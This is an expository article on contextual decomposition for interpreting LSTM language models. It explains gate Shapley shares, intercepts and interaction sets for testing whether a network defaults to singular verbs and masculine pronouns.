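# Contextual decomposition of LSTM language models and their default choices of number and gender

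## Verbs, pronouns and the LSTM that predicts them

Contextual decomposition explains a neural network's prediction by splitting it into two parts, one that comes from a chosen word or phrase and one that comes from everything else. James Murdoch, Peter Liu and Bin Yu introduced it in 2018 for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence word by word and keep a memory of what they have read. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) extended it to LSTM language models in *Analysing Neural Language Models*. They used it to study what leads a model to choose a singular or plural verb, and *he* or *she*. They concluded that their network defaults to the singular and the masculine unless the sentence supplies evidence against them.

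That work dates from November 2019. Transformers, a different kind of network, have since replaced LSTMs in most language modelling, partly because they train more efficiently for a given parameter count and input length, according to *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026). Recurrence has made a partial return in hybrid models. Those in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) combine recurrent layers, which carry a running memory, with transformer-style attention layers. These recurrent layers are not LSTMs, so results about LSTMs may not hold for them.

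In *The keys on the table are*, the verb is plural because its subject, *keys*, is plural. A decent language model gives *are* a higher probability than *is* after *The keys on the table*, but that alone doesn't show whether the model is using the subject or would have picked the plural anyway.

Two networks could produce *the key is* and *the keys are* in different ways. One stores "singular" after a singular subject and "plural" after a plural one. The other stores only "plural", and produces a singular verb when nothing is stored. If both do this well, their verbs match on every sentence, so scoring those verbs cannot tell the networks apart.

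Counting errors works even less well for pronouns. After *The monk liked the nun, because*, both *she* and *he* are good continuations, so neither can be counted as wrong.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model is a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. That is the definition Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give in their textbook. Internally the model first computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, the word's logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$:

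$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow *So long and thanks for*. The logits 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that* become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

For a choice between two verb forms the formula gets much simpler, because the sum at the bottom cancels:

$$\frac{p(\textit{are})}{p(\textit{is})} = e^{\,z_{\textit{are}} - z_{\textit{is}}}$$

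The relative probability of the two words depends only on the difference between their logits, so the rest of the vocabulary can be ignored. This makes it easier to divide a prediction into separate contributions, because logits, unlike probabilities, are sums.

### Inside the LSTM

Simple recurrent networks, the LSTM's predecessors, have trouble holding on to a distant subject. In *The flights the airline was canceling were full*, the plural *flights* has to survive until *were*, with the singular *airline* sitting closer to the verb. Jurafsky and Martin put part of the blame on the single hidden layer, which has to serve the current prediction and preserve information for later ones at the same time. The LSTM separates the two jobs. It has a cell $c_t$ for storage and a hidden state $h_t$ for use at the present word. These are the equations, in a slightly simplified form of the notation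 that Jumelet and colleagues use:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + V_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{candidate state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{cell}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}\\
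z_t &= D h_t + b_d && \text{logits}\\
p_t &= \mathrm{softmax}(z_t) && \text{probabilities}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the current word, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous word. The matrices $W$, $V$ and $D$ hold weights that are learned in training and then stay fixed. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

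A gate is a list of values between 0 and 1, each controlling how much of another value passes through. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell is kept. The candidate state holds new content, and the input gate sets how much of it is added. The new cell is the sum of the kept and added parts. The output gate sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state, which is used at the next word and, in the top layer, by the output layer. The output layer's matrix $D$ has one row per vocabulary word and turns the hidden state into logits.

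A good way for an LSTM to predict the plural verb in *The keys on the table are* would be to open the input gate at *keys* and store a plural mark in the cell. The forget gate would then stay near 1 and the input gate near 0 through *on the table*, so the cell would keep the mark and *table* would not affect it. The output gate would open just before the verb. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, recorded almost exactly this pattern in two individual units of a trained network, except that the input gate closed one word late.

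The remaining terms, written $b$, are constants that are fixed after training and enter the computation whatever the sentence. Most of the literature calls them biases. Jumelet and colleagues call them intercepts to avoid confusion with bias in the ordinary sense, which is sensible in a study of gender. Jurafsky and Martin omit them from their LSTM equations. That is fine in a textbook, but they matter here because an intercept could produce a preference that no word in the sentence is responsible for.

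The decoder intercept $b_d$ has the simplest effect. It adds a fixed number to each vocabulary word's logit at every position in every sentence. If *is* gets a larger number than *are*, the intercept favors *is* regardless of context.

The gate intercepts (a name that covers $b_f$, $b_i$, $b_o$ and also $b_c$) act less directly. Suppose, for example, that neither the current word nor the previous hidden state contributes anything to a unit. With a forget intercept of 2, the forget gate stands at $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so the unit keeps 88% of its content at each step. With an input intercept of 0 and a candidate intercept of 0.2, about 0.1 of new content enters at each step. Over many steps, the cell's value climbs towards 0.83. If the output layer connects that unit to singular verbs, these constants alone make the network favour the singular. In a real sentence the words also raise and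 lower the gates, so the effect of a gate intercept depends on the other inputs, which makes it hard to measure.

### The agreement test

The standard test for verbs comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. A language model receives a sentence up to the verb, and its answer counts as correct if it assigns a higher probability to the verb form that agrees with the subject than to the other form. Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million such problems from Wikipedia.

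Most of these sentences are easy because the subject is often right next to its verb. The hard ones contain an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. Examples are *table* in *The keys on the table are* and *forewings* in *The length of the forewings is 12-13*. A rule like "agree with the nearest noun" fails on every such sentence.

Linzen and colleagues' own language model got 6.78% of all the problems wrong, while an LSTM they trained directly to predict the verb's number got 0.83% wrong. On the sentences with the most attractors, the language model did worse than chance, and they concluded that learning to predict the next word does not teach a network agreement. In their corpus, 68% of the subjects were singular, so a program that always answers "singular" gets 68% right.

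Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, showed that the earlier pessimism about plain language models was premature. With more careful tuning, their LSTM language model came close to the directly trained network on Linzen and colleagues' sentences. Lakretz and colleagues and Jumelet and colleagues later analysed the English version of this model. It has two LSTM layers of 650 units each and a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words. Its data came from a 90-million-word sample of English Wikipedia, with one ninth set aside for validation.

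Gulordava and colleagues also wanted to rule out a shortcut. In *dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*, a network could get the verb right just because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. So they swapped the content words for random ones of the same grammatical type, which gives strings like *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. Here are the English scores, with a baseline that always picks whichever verb form is more frequent in the training text:

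| | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (average of the five best) | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| More frequent form | 65.9% | 42.5% |

The English set has only 41 original sentences, so the results in the left-hand column are shaky. The right-hand column is more informative because frequency does worse than chance there, while the LSTM gets about three in four right, so some part of the network does follow the grammar. English was the hardest of the four languages tested.

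Agreement is no longer much of a challenge for language models. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) extends the test to 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages. Models with 125 million parameters average 95.8% on its European languages, and *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) cites this figure as a sign that the benchmark is easy. High scores still don't answer the question about the two imaginary networks.

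### Three ways to study a model

The agreement test measures only a network's outputs. It can detect a network that always predicts the singular, because that network fails on every plural subject, but it cannot detect one that predicts the singular by default and the plural when the input contains evidence for it.

Another approach is to start from a hypothesis, for instance that particular units in the network store the subject's number, and test it. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some property from the network's internal activity. An ablation disables part of the network to measure the effect on its performance. Lakretz and colleagues used both on the Gulordava model. They set each unit to zero in turn and found two whose removal sharply reduced accuracy. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like *the boys near the car greet* fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without unit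 988, accuracy on the reverse case, a singular subject with a plural attractor, fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Their probe also recovered the subject's number from the remaining units, but only for a few words, after which it recovered the second noun's number instead.

These are strong results, and the "singular unit" counts against the view that the singular is only a fallback. This network does store something for singular subjects, at least over long distances. Still, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the prediction depends on it. An ablation does show dependence, but only on a unit, and the researcher has to think of each hypothesis beforehand.

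Attribution starts from a finished prediction and divides the credit among the input words, with no prior guess about where in the network number is stored. *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability*, a set of lecture slides from Amsterdam, lists which parts of the input a model relies on as a separate kind of question. Contextual decomposition is an attribution method, but Jumelet and colleagues' version also borrows from the hypothesis-driven approach, because the analyst chooses which interactions inside the network count as a word's own contribution. It can also give credit to the intercepts, which are not words, and this is necessary for finding a default.

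### What counts as a default

A default is the category a model chooses when the sentence gives no evidence for the other one. If the singular is the default, the model should still predict a singular verb after everything the subject contributed is removed, but it should no longer predict a plural verb.

The word "default" has an older, technical use in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* lists Ray Reiter's default logic of 1980 among several systems for drawing conclusions that later information can overturn. Antoniou illustrates a default rule with the presumption of innocence, which concludes that an accused person is innocent if nothing known contradicts it. Jumelet and colleagues speak of "default reasoning", but an LSTM has no such rules and doesn't check for contradictions. It has two logits, one of which starts higher. Evidence can shrink that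 lead without reversing it, whereas a conclusion in default logic is either kept or withdrawn.

A model's default is not always the form it met most often in training. Frequency fits the default for pronouns, since *he* was nearly four times as frequent as *she* in the training text. But for verbs, Jumelet and colleagues report a singular default, even though they counted the verbs of their test sentences and found the plural forms over five times as frequent as the singular ones.

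A singular default may reflect how often subjects are singular, even though plural verb forms are more common than singular ones. Lakretz and colleagues point out that the English plural form is also the infinitive and the form used with *I* and *you*, so *greet* is common even without plural subjects. Most subjects are singular, judging by the 68% that Linzen and colleagues found. These counts alone can't establish that the default comes from the frequency of singular subjects.

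Lakretz and colleagues used the same fact to explain why the network did worse on singular subjects with a plural attractor (87.2%) than on plural subjects with a singular one (92.0%). They suggested that a network that falls back on raw word frequency would favour the plural. A singular default is the opposite bias, but it predicts the same pattern, because a plural attractor is evidence for the plural while a singular attractor adds little to the existing preference. Another of their results supports a singular default. When a proper name comes between subject and verb, as in *the boys near Pat greet the guy*, accuracy on plural subjects drops to 68.9%, though a network that favours the plural should have done well on them.

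## Dividing a gate's output among its inputs

To find out whether a singular verb comes from the subject or from the intercepts, an analyst has to separate their effects throughout the LSTM. The gates make this difficult because each one applies the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to the sum of the input from the phrase in focus (the word or words whose contribution the analyst is measuring), the input from the rest of the sentence (the context), and the gate's own intercept.

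A gate's inputs are easy to separate before the sigmoid is applied. For a weight matrix, $W(x + y) = Wx + Wy$, so the analyst can follow each part on its own. The sigmoid of a sum, however, is not generally the sum of the sigmoids. Suppose the phrase contributes 2 to a gate, the context contributes −1 and the intercept is 1. The total is 2, so the gate's value is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. Applying the sigmoid to each input separately gives 0.881, 0.269 and 0.731, which add up to 1.881, even though a gate's value can't exceed 1. Tanh has the same problem, since $\tanh(1) + \tanh(1) = 1.52$ but $\tanh(2) = 0.96$.

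Both curves flatten away from zero, so the effect of an input depends on the sum of the others. Raising the total input from 0 to 2 opens a gate by 0.381, while raising it from 2 to 4 opens the gate by only another 0.101.

In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) wanted to write each gate as a sum of shares, where a share is the amount of the output credited to one input. They wanted this form because the LSTM multiplies the input gate by the candidate state. If both are sums of shares, their product expands into a sum of terms, such as the phrase's share of the gate times the context's share of the candidate. Each term shows which inputs interacted.

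### Adding the inputs one at a time

The method starts with no inputs, adds them one by one, and records how much the output changes each time. If the phrase is added first, the gate goes from $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ to $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, a change of 0.381. Adding the context lowers the total to 1 and the gate to 0.731, a change of −0.150. Adding the intercept then raises the gate back to 0.881, a change of 0.150.

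The changes always add up to the total change in the gate's output, because each step begins where the last one ended. Murdoch used such a sum in earlier work with Arthur Szlam, for terms that have a natural order. But a phrase, its context and an intercept have no natural order inside a gate, and the order affects how much each one adds. If the phrase comes after the intercept, when the gate's output is already 0.731, it adds only 0.222.

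So Murdoch and colleagues average over all the orders. For $N$ inputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the share of input $y_k$ is

$$
L_\sigma(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ \sigma\big(S_{\pi,k} + y_k\big) - \sigma\big(S_{\pi,k}\big) \Big]
$$

where $\pi$ runs over the $N!$ possible orders and $S_{\pi,k}$ is the sum of the inputs that come before $y_k$ in that order (zero if there are none). The formula for tanh is the same with tanh in place of $\sigma$. With two inputs there are only two orders, and it shrinks to

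$$
L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( \big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big] \Big)
$$

The two-input version does the work when the LSTM turns its cell into a hidden state, since no intercept enters there.

In the gate example there are three inputs and six orders. Each row below gives the change that each input causes when it is its turn:

| Order of adding | Phrase (2) | Context (−1) | Intercept (1) |
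|---|---|---|---|
| phrase, context, intercept | 0.381 | −0.150 | 0.150 |
| phrase, intercept, context | 0.381 | −0.072 | 0.072 |
| context, phrase, intercept | 0.462 | −0.231 | 0.150 |
| context, intercept, phrase | 0.381 | −0.231 | 0.231 |
| intercept, phrase, context | 0.222 | −0.072 | 0.231 |
| intercept, context, phrase | 0.381 | −0.231 | 0.231 |
| **Average of all six** | **0.368** | **−0.164** | **0.177** |
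| **Average of the two with the intercept first** | **0.301** | **−0.151** | **0.231** |

A gate's value is never negative but a share can be. The context's −0.164 means that it partly closes the gate.

### Why these are Shapley values

Averaging over orders is an old idea from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games in which players win something together and have to divide it. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that the player adds on joining, over all the orders in which the group could assemble. Here the players are the inputs, and a group of inputs "wins" whatever the gate's value would be if only those inputs were present:

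$$
v(S) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in S} y_j\Big)
$$

Putting this into Shapley's definition gives the averaging formula above.

There is a shorter way to compute it, because only the set of inputs already present matters and not the order in which they came. For the phrase, two orders have nothing before it, one has just the context, one has just the intercept, and two have both. Its share is therefore

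$$
\frac{2(0.381) + 0.462 + 0.222 + 2(0.381)}{6} = 0.368
$$

*diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) presents a software library for analysing neural networks. The library uses these weights of 2, 1, 1 and 2 for three inputs.

Murdoch and colleagues call their shares an approximation to Shapley values, while Jumelet and colleagues say that the procedure corresponds to calculating them. Averaging over all orders gives exact Shapley values for a single gate, but not for a word's effect on the final choice of verb, because the method divides each gate separately and then combines the results. Jumelet and colleagues list a better approximation of Shapley values among their plans for future work.

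The computation needed for exact values grows quickly with the number of inputs. diagNNose also has a mode that gives every word of the sentence its own share at every gate, but according to its documentation, this becomes infeasible beyond about ten inputs. The library can then sample random orders instead of going through all the combinations. Contextual decomposition avoids the problem by putting the inputs into a few groups, but it has to run the network again for each new word in focus.

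### Not really linear

Murdoch and colleagues call this step "linearizing" the activation functions. The name makes some sense because the gate's value becomes a sum. Jumelet and colleagues find the name confusing because the functions $L$ that produce the shares are still nonlinear.

If the phrase's input in the example doubles from 2 to 4, a linear share would also double, from 0.368 to 0.736, but the actual share rises only to 0.479. The context's share changes too, from −0.164 to −0.124, although its input is still −1. A share depends on all the inputs, not just on $y_k$, and the notation $L_\sigma(y_k)$ doesn't make this very clear. An analyst therefore can't work out a word's share in one sentence and reuse it in another. Jumelet and colleagues prefer to speak of "factorising" the functions, which isn't much better, because factorising usually means writing something as a product.

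### Should the intercept always go first?

Murdoch and colleagues average over all orders, except that when one of the terms is an intercept, they use only the orders that start with it. They do this because they "saw improvements", but they give no figures. They were working on sentiment classification, where they compared the method's scores with the weights of a simpler model and with human labels for phrases. An improvement there may just mean that the scores better fit people's sense of which phrases are positive, so it's not much of a reason to restrict the orders when studying verb number.

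Jumelet and colleagues went back to using the full set of orders. They object that putting an intercept first gives it a relatively larger share, which no longer depends on the size of the other terms, and they want "unbiased contributions" for every input. They noticed this effect only after reviewers had read their paper, and had to replace their numbers. The choice changes some agreement accuracies by tens of percentage points, though they report that their conclusions held.

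In the gate example the objection is right: going first raises the intercept's share from 0.177 to 0.231 and cuts the phrase's from 0.368 to 0.301. But it isn't right for every gate. If the intercept is 2 and the only other input is −1, the intercept gets 0.381 when it goes first and 0.421 on average over both orders. It gets more when it goes second because it then moves the total from −1 to 1, across the steepest part of the curve. Going first therefore tends to raise the intercept's share but doesn't always do so. Jumelet and colleagues' own comparison shows this tendency, with the words generally getting less credit when the intercept goes first.

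Another argument for the 2018 choice, independent of whether it gives better results, is that the intercept is always present, unlike the other inputs. Four of the six orders include a step where the gate has received words but no intercept, which never happens in the trained network. Starting from the intercept sets the gate at its actual resting value and measures how far the phrase and the context move it. Their shares are still Shapley values, but for a two-player game that starts at 0.731.

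That seems the better choice for comparing words with each other. But the search for a default compares the words with the intercepts, and a rule that always puts one side first is hard to defend there. The full set of orders looks safer for that search.

### Who gets the 0.5?

Each row of the table adds up to 0.381, but the gate's value is 0.881. The difference of 0.5 is $\sigma(0)$, the sigmoid's value when its input is zero. The steps start from that value, so it is not attributed to any input. Tanh leaves no such remainder, because $\tanh(0) = 0$. Murdoch and colleagues write out the formula only for tanh and say that the sigmoid version is analogous, which leaves the 0.5 unassigned.

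The shares add up to the gate's value only if they include $\sigma(0)$, the gate's value when its total input is zero. INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a code collection from a research group at the University of Southern California, includes a copy of Murdoch's 2018 code with his copyright notice. This copy assigns $\sigma(0)$ to the intercept, $b$, which therefore receives the whole of $\sigma(b)$ instead of $\sigma(b) - \sigma(0)$. When $b = 1$, the intercept receives 0.731 rather than 0.231.

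diagNNose first computes the Shapley values over all orders and then adds $\sigma(0)$ to one part that the program has marked as the baseline. diagNNose also puts plain constants such as intercepts into that part, so the 0.5 and the intercept always end up together. What else is in there depends on the version. In the stable one, diagNNose has only two parts when a word is in focus, and the baseline is the outside part, meaning everything not credited to the phrase. In the version labelled "latest", diagNNose sets up a third part for the baseline. For the example gate, these rules give:

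| Code | Phrase | Context | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murdoch's, in the INK Lab copy | 0.301 | −0.151 | 0.731 |
| diagNNose, latest | 0.368 | −0.164 | 0.677 |
| diagNNose, stable | 0.381 | 0.500 together with the intercept | |

All three rows add up to 0.881. The phrase's share is different again in the last row because the context and the intercept cancel out (−1 + 1 = 0) before the output is divided. So the shares also depend on which inputs the analyst groups together first.

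The stable version's index, diagNNose's *All modules for which code is available* (2020), is dated after the 2019 paper, so the code that produced the published results may have differed in such details.

Giving the 0.5 to the intercept is reasonable, since both are present whatever the sentence. It also makes the intercept's share easy to interpret in Murdoch's version, where 0.731 is how far the gate would open if no word affected it. But the 0.5 does not come from training, and it is much larger than the 0.054 difference between the two orderings in this example. Even an intercept of zero would be assigned the 0.5, leaving the gate half open. A half-open gate favours neither the singular nor the plural, but it multiplies content that may well favour one of them. A large contribution from the gate intercepts can therefore come partly from the shape of the sigmoid, and not only from learned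 constants.

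## Carrying the division through the whole network

Dividing a single gate doesn't explain a verb. The subject's effect has to travel from the word where it enters, through the cell and hidden state at every later word, and into the logits. To follow it, the analyst splits everything the LSTM stores into two parts. The inside part, β, holds what the analyst credits to the phrase in focus, and the outside part, γ, holds the rest:

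$$
c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t \qquad\qquad h_t = \beta^h_t + \gamma^h_t
$$

Each part is a vector of the same length as the state. Splitting the state this way does not change what the LSTM computes.

### One time step

Take *The boys near the car greet*, with *The boys* as the phrase in focus. At each word the analyst has the parts left over from the previous word and has to place the current word on one side. *Boys* belongs to the phrase, so its input joins the inside part, while *near* joins the outside part. At *boys*, the forget gate then has three inputs:

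$$
f_t = \sigma\big(\underbrace{V_f\beta^h_{t-1} + W_f x_t}_{\text{inside}} + \underbrace{V_f\gamma^h_{t-1}}_{\text{outside}} + \underbrace{b_f}_{\text{intercept}}\big)
$$

The Shapley average turns these into three shares, $f^\beta$, $f^\gamma$ and $f^b$, which add up to the gate's value once the analyst has added the sigmoid's constant 0.5 to one of them. The input gate and the candidate state are divided the same way. Murdoch and colleagues give the current word its own share, making four, whereas Jumelet and colleagues merge it with the phrase or the context before dividing. Because grouping affects the shares, the two procedures can produce different numbers even if every later rule is the same.

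With the shares in place, the LSTM's equation for the cell becomes a product of sums:

$$
c_t = (f^\beta + f^\gamma + f^b)\odot(\beta^c_{t-1} + \gamma^c_{t-1}) \;+\; (i^\beta + i^\gamma + i^b)\odot(\tilde c^\beta + \tilde c^\gamma + \tilde c^b)
$$

Multiplying out gives 3 × 2 = 6 products for the forget gate and 3 × 3 = 9 for the input gate, for a total of 15. With four shares there would be 24. Each product combines a share of a gate with content from either the previous cell state or the candidate state. The analyst assigns each product to β or γ. The products assigned to β form the interaction set, and choosing this set is the main decision in the method.

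The new cell is the same whichever interaction set the analyst chooses, because moving a product from γ to β doesn't change the total. *diagNNose* can check after each operation that the parts still add up to the total, and it prints a warning if they are off by more than about a thousandth. This check catches programming errors but not a bad interaction set. The sum is exact apart from rounding, and only how much of it to credit to each part is open to dispute, although *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes the decomposition as "necessarily approximate" because the gates are nonlinear.

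Next comes the hidden state, $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, where the two-input Shapley formula divides $\tanh(c_t)$ between the cell's two parts. Murdoch and colleagues then multiply each part by the whole output gate:

$$
\beta^h_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t)
$$

They also tried dividing the output gate, and found no improvement. Jumelet and colleagues do divide it, and their equation keeps only the shares of the phrase and the intercept:

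$$
\beta^h_t = (o^\beta + o^b) \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t)
$$

The printed equation has no tanh. That looks like a slip, since without the tanh the two parts wouldn't add up to the LSTM's hidden state.

The two parts of the hidden state then go forward to the next word and up to the next layer. The upper layer takes the lower layer's hidden state as input in place of the current word, and this input is already split. Its inside part contributes to the upper layer's inside part, and its outside part to the outside part. So at *car* the upper layer can still receive a contribution from *The boys*, although *car* is outside the phrase.

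### Where the states start

Murdoch and colleagues start every state at zero. Jumelet and colleagues start from the states that the LSTM reaches after reading a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, because the model performs better that way. Jumelet later made the same observation about LSTM language models in general. This is probably because sentences in the training text nearly always follow other sentences, so a state of all zeros rarely occurs during training.

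When a phrase is in focus, β starts at zero and γ starts with these initial states, which aren't neutral. After processing a full stop, an LSTM may already favour the singular, and this preference would come neither from the sentence nor directly from an intercept.

### Reading off the logit

By the time the LSTM reaches the verb, at step $T$, the analyst has a split hidden state in the top layer. The output layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so there is no Shapley average to compute and no product to assign:

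$$
z_T = D\beta^h_T + D\gamma^h_T + b_d
$$

The list $D\beta^h_T$ contains the phrase's contribution to the logit of each word in the vocabulary. If the entry for *greet* is larger than the entry for *greets*, the phrase favours the plural.

The decoder intercept $b_d$ belongs to neither part, so an analyst who predicts the verb from β alone has to decide whether to add it back. If the intercept favours one verb form strongly enough, that decision can change the prediction.

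### One pass per phrase

Each new phrase in focus needs its own pass, which takes about as much computation as running the network once, according to Singh, Murdoch and Yu in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018). To score every word separately, diagNNose runs one pass per word, plus one with all the words in γ so that β holds the contribution of the intercepts. *The boys near the car* therefore takes six passes.

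Each pass of contextual decomposition gives a phrase's contribution to every word of the vocabulary. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts from one output score and divides it up backwards through the network. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every input word, but only for that output. LRP therefore needs fewer passes for a choice between two verb forms on a long sentence, while contextual decomposition has the advantage when the analyst wants to compare many possible next words.

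### Original CD

The gate from the earlier example has a value of 0.881. Its shares are 0.368 for the phrase, −0.164 for the context and 0.677 for the intercept, if the intercept receives the constant 0.5. Suppose this is a forget gate and the previous value of the cell is 0.6, of which 0.5 is β and 0.1 is γ. The six products are:

| Share of the forget gate | Times inside content (0.5) | Times outside content (0.1) |
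|---|---|---|
| Phrase (0.368) | 0.184 | 0.037 |
| Context (−0.164) | −0.082 | −0.016 |
| Intercept (0.677) | 0.339 | 0.068 |

Before rounding they add up to 0.528, which is what the forget gate leaves of the 0.6.

Murdoch and colleagues wanted β to contain only what comes from the phrase itself. They credit the phrase with products of two inside terms (β-β) and products of an inside term with an intercept (β-b). Any product that involves the context goes to γ, and so does a product of two intercepts. Of the 15 products, five end up in β:

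$$
\beta^c_t = (f^\beta + f^b)\odot\beta^c_{t-1} + (i^\beta + i^b)\odot\tilde c^\beta + i^\beta\odot\tilde c^b
$$

In the example, the forget gate's contribution to β is 0.184 + 0.339 = 0.523. This is more than the 0.5 the phrase had in the cell, even though a forget gate can only shrink what is there. The phrase's part grew because the rule leaves out the context's share of the gate, which is negative here. The shares of the phrase and the intercept alone add up to 1.045, while a gate's value cannot exceed 1.

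Jumelet and colleagues raise a different objection, about timing. The form of *greet* depends only on its subject, but the words in between determine when the subject's number should affect the output. If a later word opens the gate that lets the number through, original CD assigns the result to γ and no longer credits it to the subject.

The loss can be large at an output gate. Suppose the gate's intercept is −2, which on its own would keep the gate nearly shut at $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$. Just before the verb, the context contributes 4 and the phrase contributes nothing, so the gate opens to $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. The context's share of this value is 0.622, and the intercept's share is 0.259 after adding $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If the subject has 0.4 in the cell after the tanh, $0.4 \times 0.881 = 0.352$ reaches the hidden state. Keeping only the gate shares of the phrase and the intercept credits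 the subject with $0.4 \times 0.259 = 0.104$.

This loss doesn't occur in the method Murdoch and colleagues published, because they don't split the output gate. The subject would keep all 0.352, including the part that the context let through. The original method therefore breaks its own rule about the context at the output gate, where timing matters most. The objection still applies to its forget and input gates, and to all three gates in the stricter version described by Jumelet and colleagues.

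### Content takes the credit

Crediting the subject with everything that involves it would instead overstate its contribution. If *boys* opened an input gate and *car* supplied the content, the content would still be about *car*. Jumelet and colleagues therefore assign the product to β when the phrase supplies the content and the context supplies only the gate, and to γ when the roles are reversed.

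They took this rule from Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, who needed a way to pass LRP scores backwards through the products in an LSTM. If $R$ is the score of a product, their rule assigns

$$
R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{content}} = R
$$

They give the gate no score because it has already had its effect during the forward pass, when it determined how much of the content survived. A nearly closed gate leaves a small product, which usually has little score to pass on.

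Two years later, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, called this the "signal-take-all" rule and gave it a mathematical justification. The score of a product is roughly proportional to

$$
\sigma(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)
$$

where $z_g$ is the total input to the gate and $z_s$ the total input to the content. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product is zero only when $z_s = 0$. The nearest point where the product vanishes therefore has the same gate input and no content. Going from there to the actual values changes only the content, and the gate's term in a first-order expansion is zero. The content's term equals the whole product exactly if the tanh is replaced by a straight line, and only approximately otherwise.

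This depends on choosing a product of zero as the starting point. An analyst who instead measured changes from the gate's resting value would give some credit to the gate's inputs. The rule still seems reasonable for verb number, because the question is which word supplied the number. It is less suited to finding which word preserved that number. If *near* closes the input gate so that *car* can't overwrite the subject's number, *near* gets no credit, however much the prediction depends on the gate being closed.

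### IN

IN is the set that Jumelet and colleagues use to measure a phrase's own contribution. It consists of the original five products, the two in which the context only gates the phrase's content, and sometimes the product of the two intercepts:

$$
\beta^c_t = f_t\odot\beta^c_{t-1} + i_t\odot\tilde c^\beta + i^\beta\odot\tilde c^b + \big[\,i^b\odot\tilde c^b \text{ if the current word is in the phrase}\,\big]
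$$

This equation uses the whole forget gate because all three of its shares multiply the phrase's old content. In the example, β becomes 0.881 × 0.5 = 0.440, and γ becomes 0.881 × 0.1 = 0.088. Both parts shrink by the same proportion, as one would expect of a gate.

However, IN doesn't apply the content rule to intercepts. It assigns the term $i^\beta\odot\tilde c^b$ to the phrase, even though the content comes from the intercept and only the gate comes from the phrase. If the candidate intercept favours the singular and *boy* opens the input gate, IN counts some of that built-in preference as the subject's contribution.

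The term in square brackets raises a similar problem. Murdoch and colleagues always put it in γ, but Jumelet and colleagues assign it to the phrase while the LSTM is reading the phrase, a rule they credit to Singh and colleagues. In the earlier example of a unit with an input intercept of 0 and a candidate intercept of 0.2, the constants alone add about 0.1 at each step. IN credits the phrase with that amount for each word it contains, even though the constants would have added it regardless of the phrase.

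For image-recognition networks, Singh and colleagues go further and split each intercept between β and γ in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two inputs. With inputs of 2 and −1 and an intercept of 1, the inside part would become 2.67 and the outside part −0.67. This split may suit a study of which pixels matter, but it would be useless for finding a default because it leaves no separate intercept to examine.

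### With only the intercepts, and without them

To look for a default, Jumelet and colleagues define two more sets. INTERCEPT* asks what the network would predict from its constants. No word ever enters β, which starts with the initial states instead of zero, and the product of the two intercepts goes into β at every step. Otherwise the assignments are the same as in IN. ¬INTERCEPT puts a phrase in focus as usual but leaves out every product that involves an intercept:

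$$
\beta^c_t = (f^\beta + f^\gamma)\odot\beta^c_{t-1} + (i^\beta + i^\gamma)\odot\tilde c^\beta
$$

This table shows where each kind of product goes:

| Gate share from | Content from | Original CD | IN | INTERCEPT* | ¬INTERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Inside | β | β | β | β |
| Intercept | Inside | β | β | β | γ |
| Inside | Intercept | β | β | β | γ |
| Outside | Inside | γ | β | β | β |
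| Intercept | Intercept | γ | β during the phrase, otherwise γ | β | γ |
| Outside | Intercept | γ | γ | γ | γ |
| Any | Outside | γ | γ | γ | γ |

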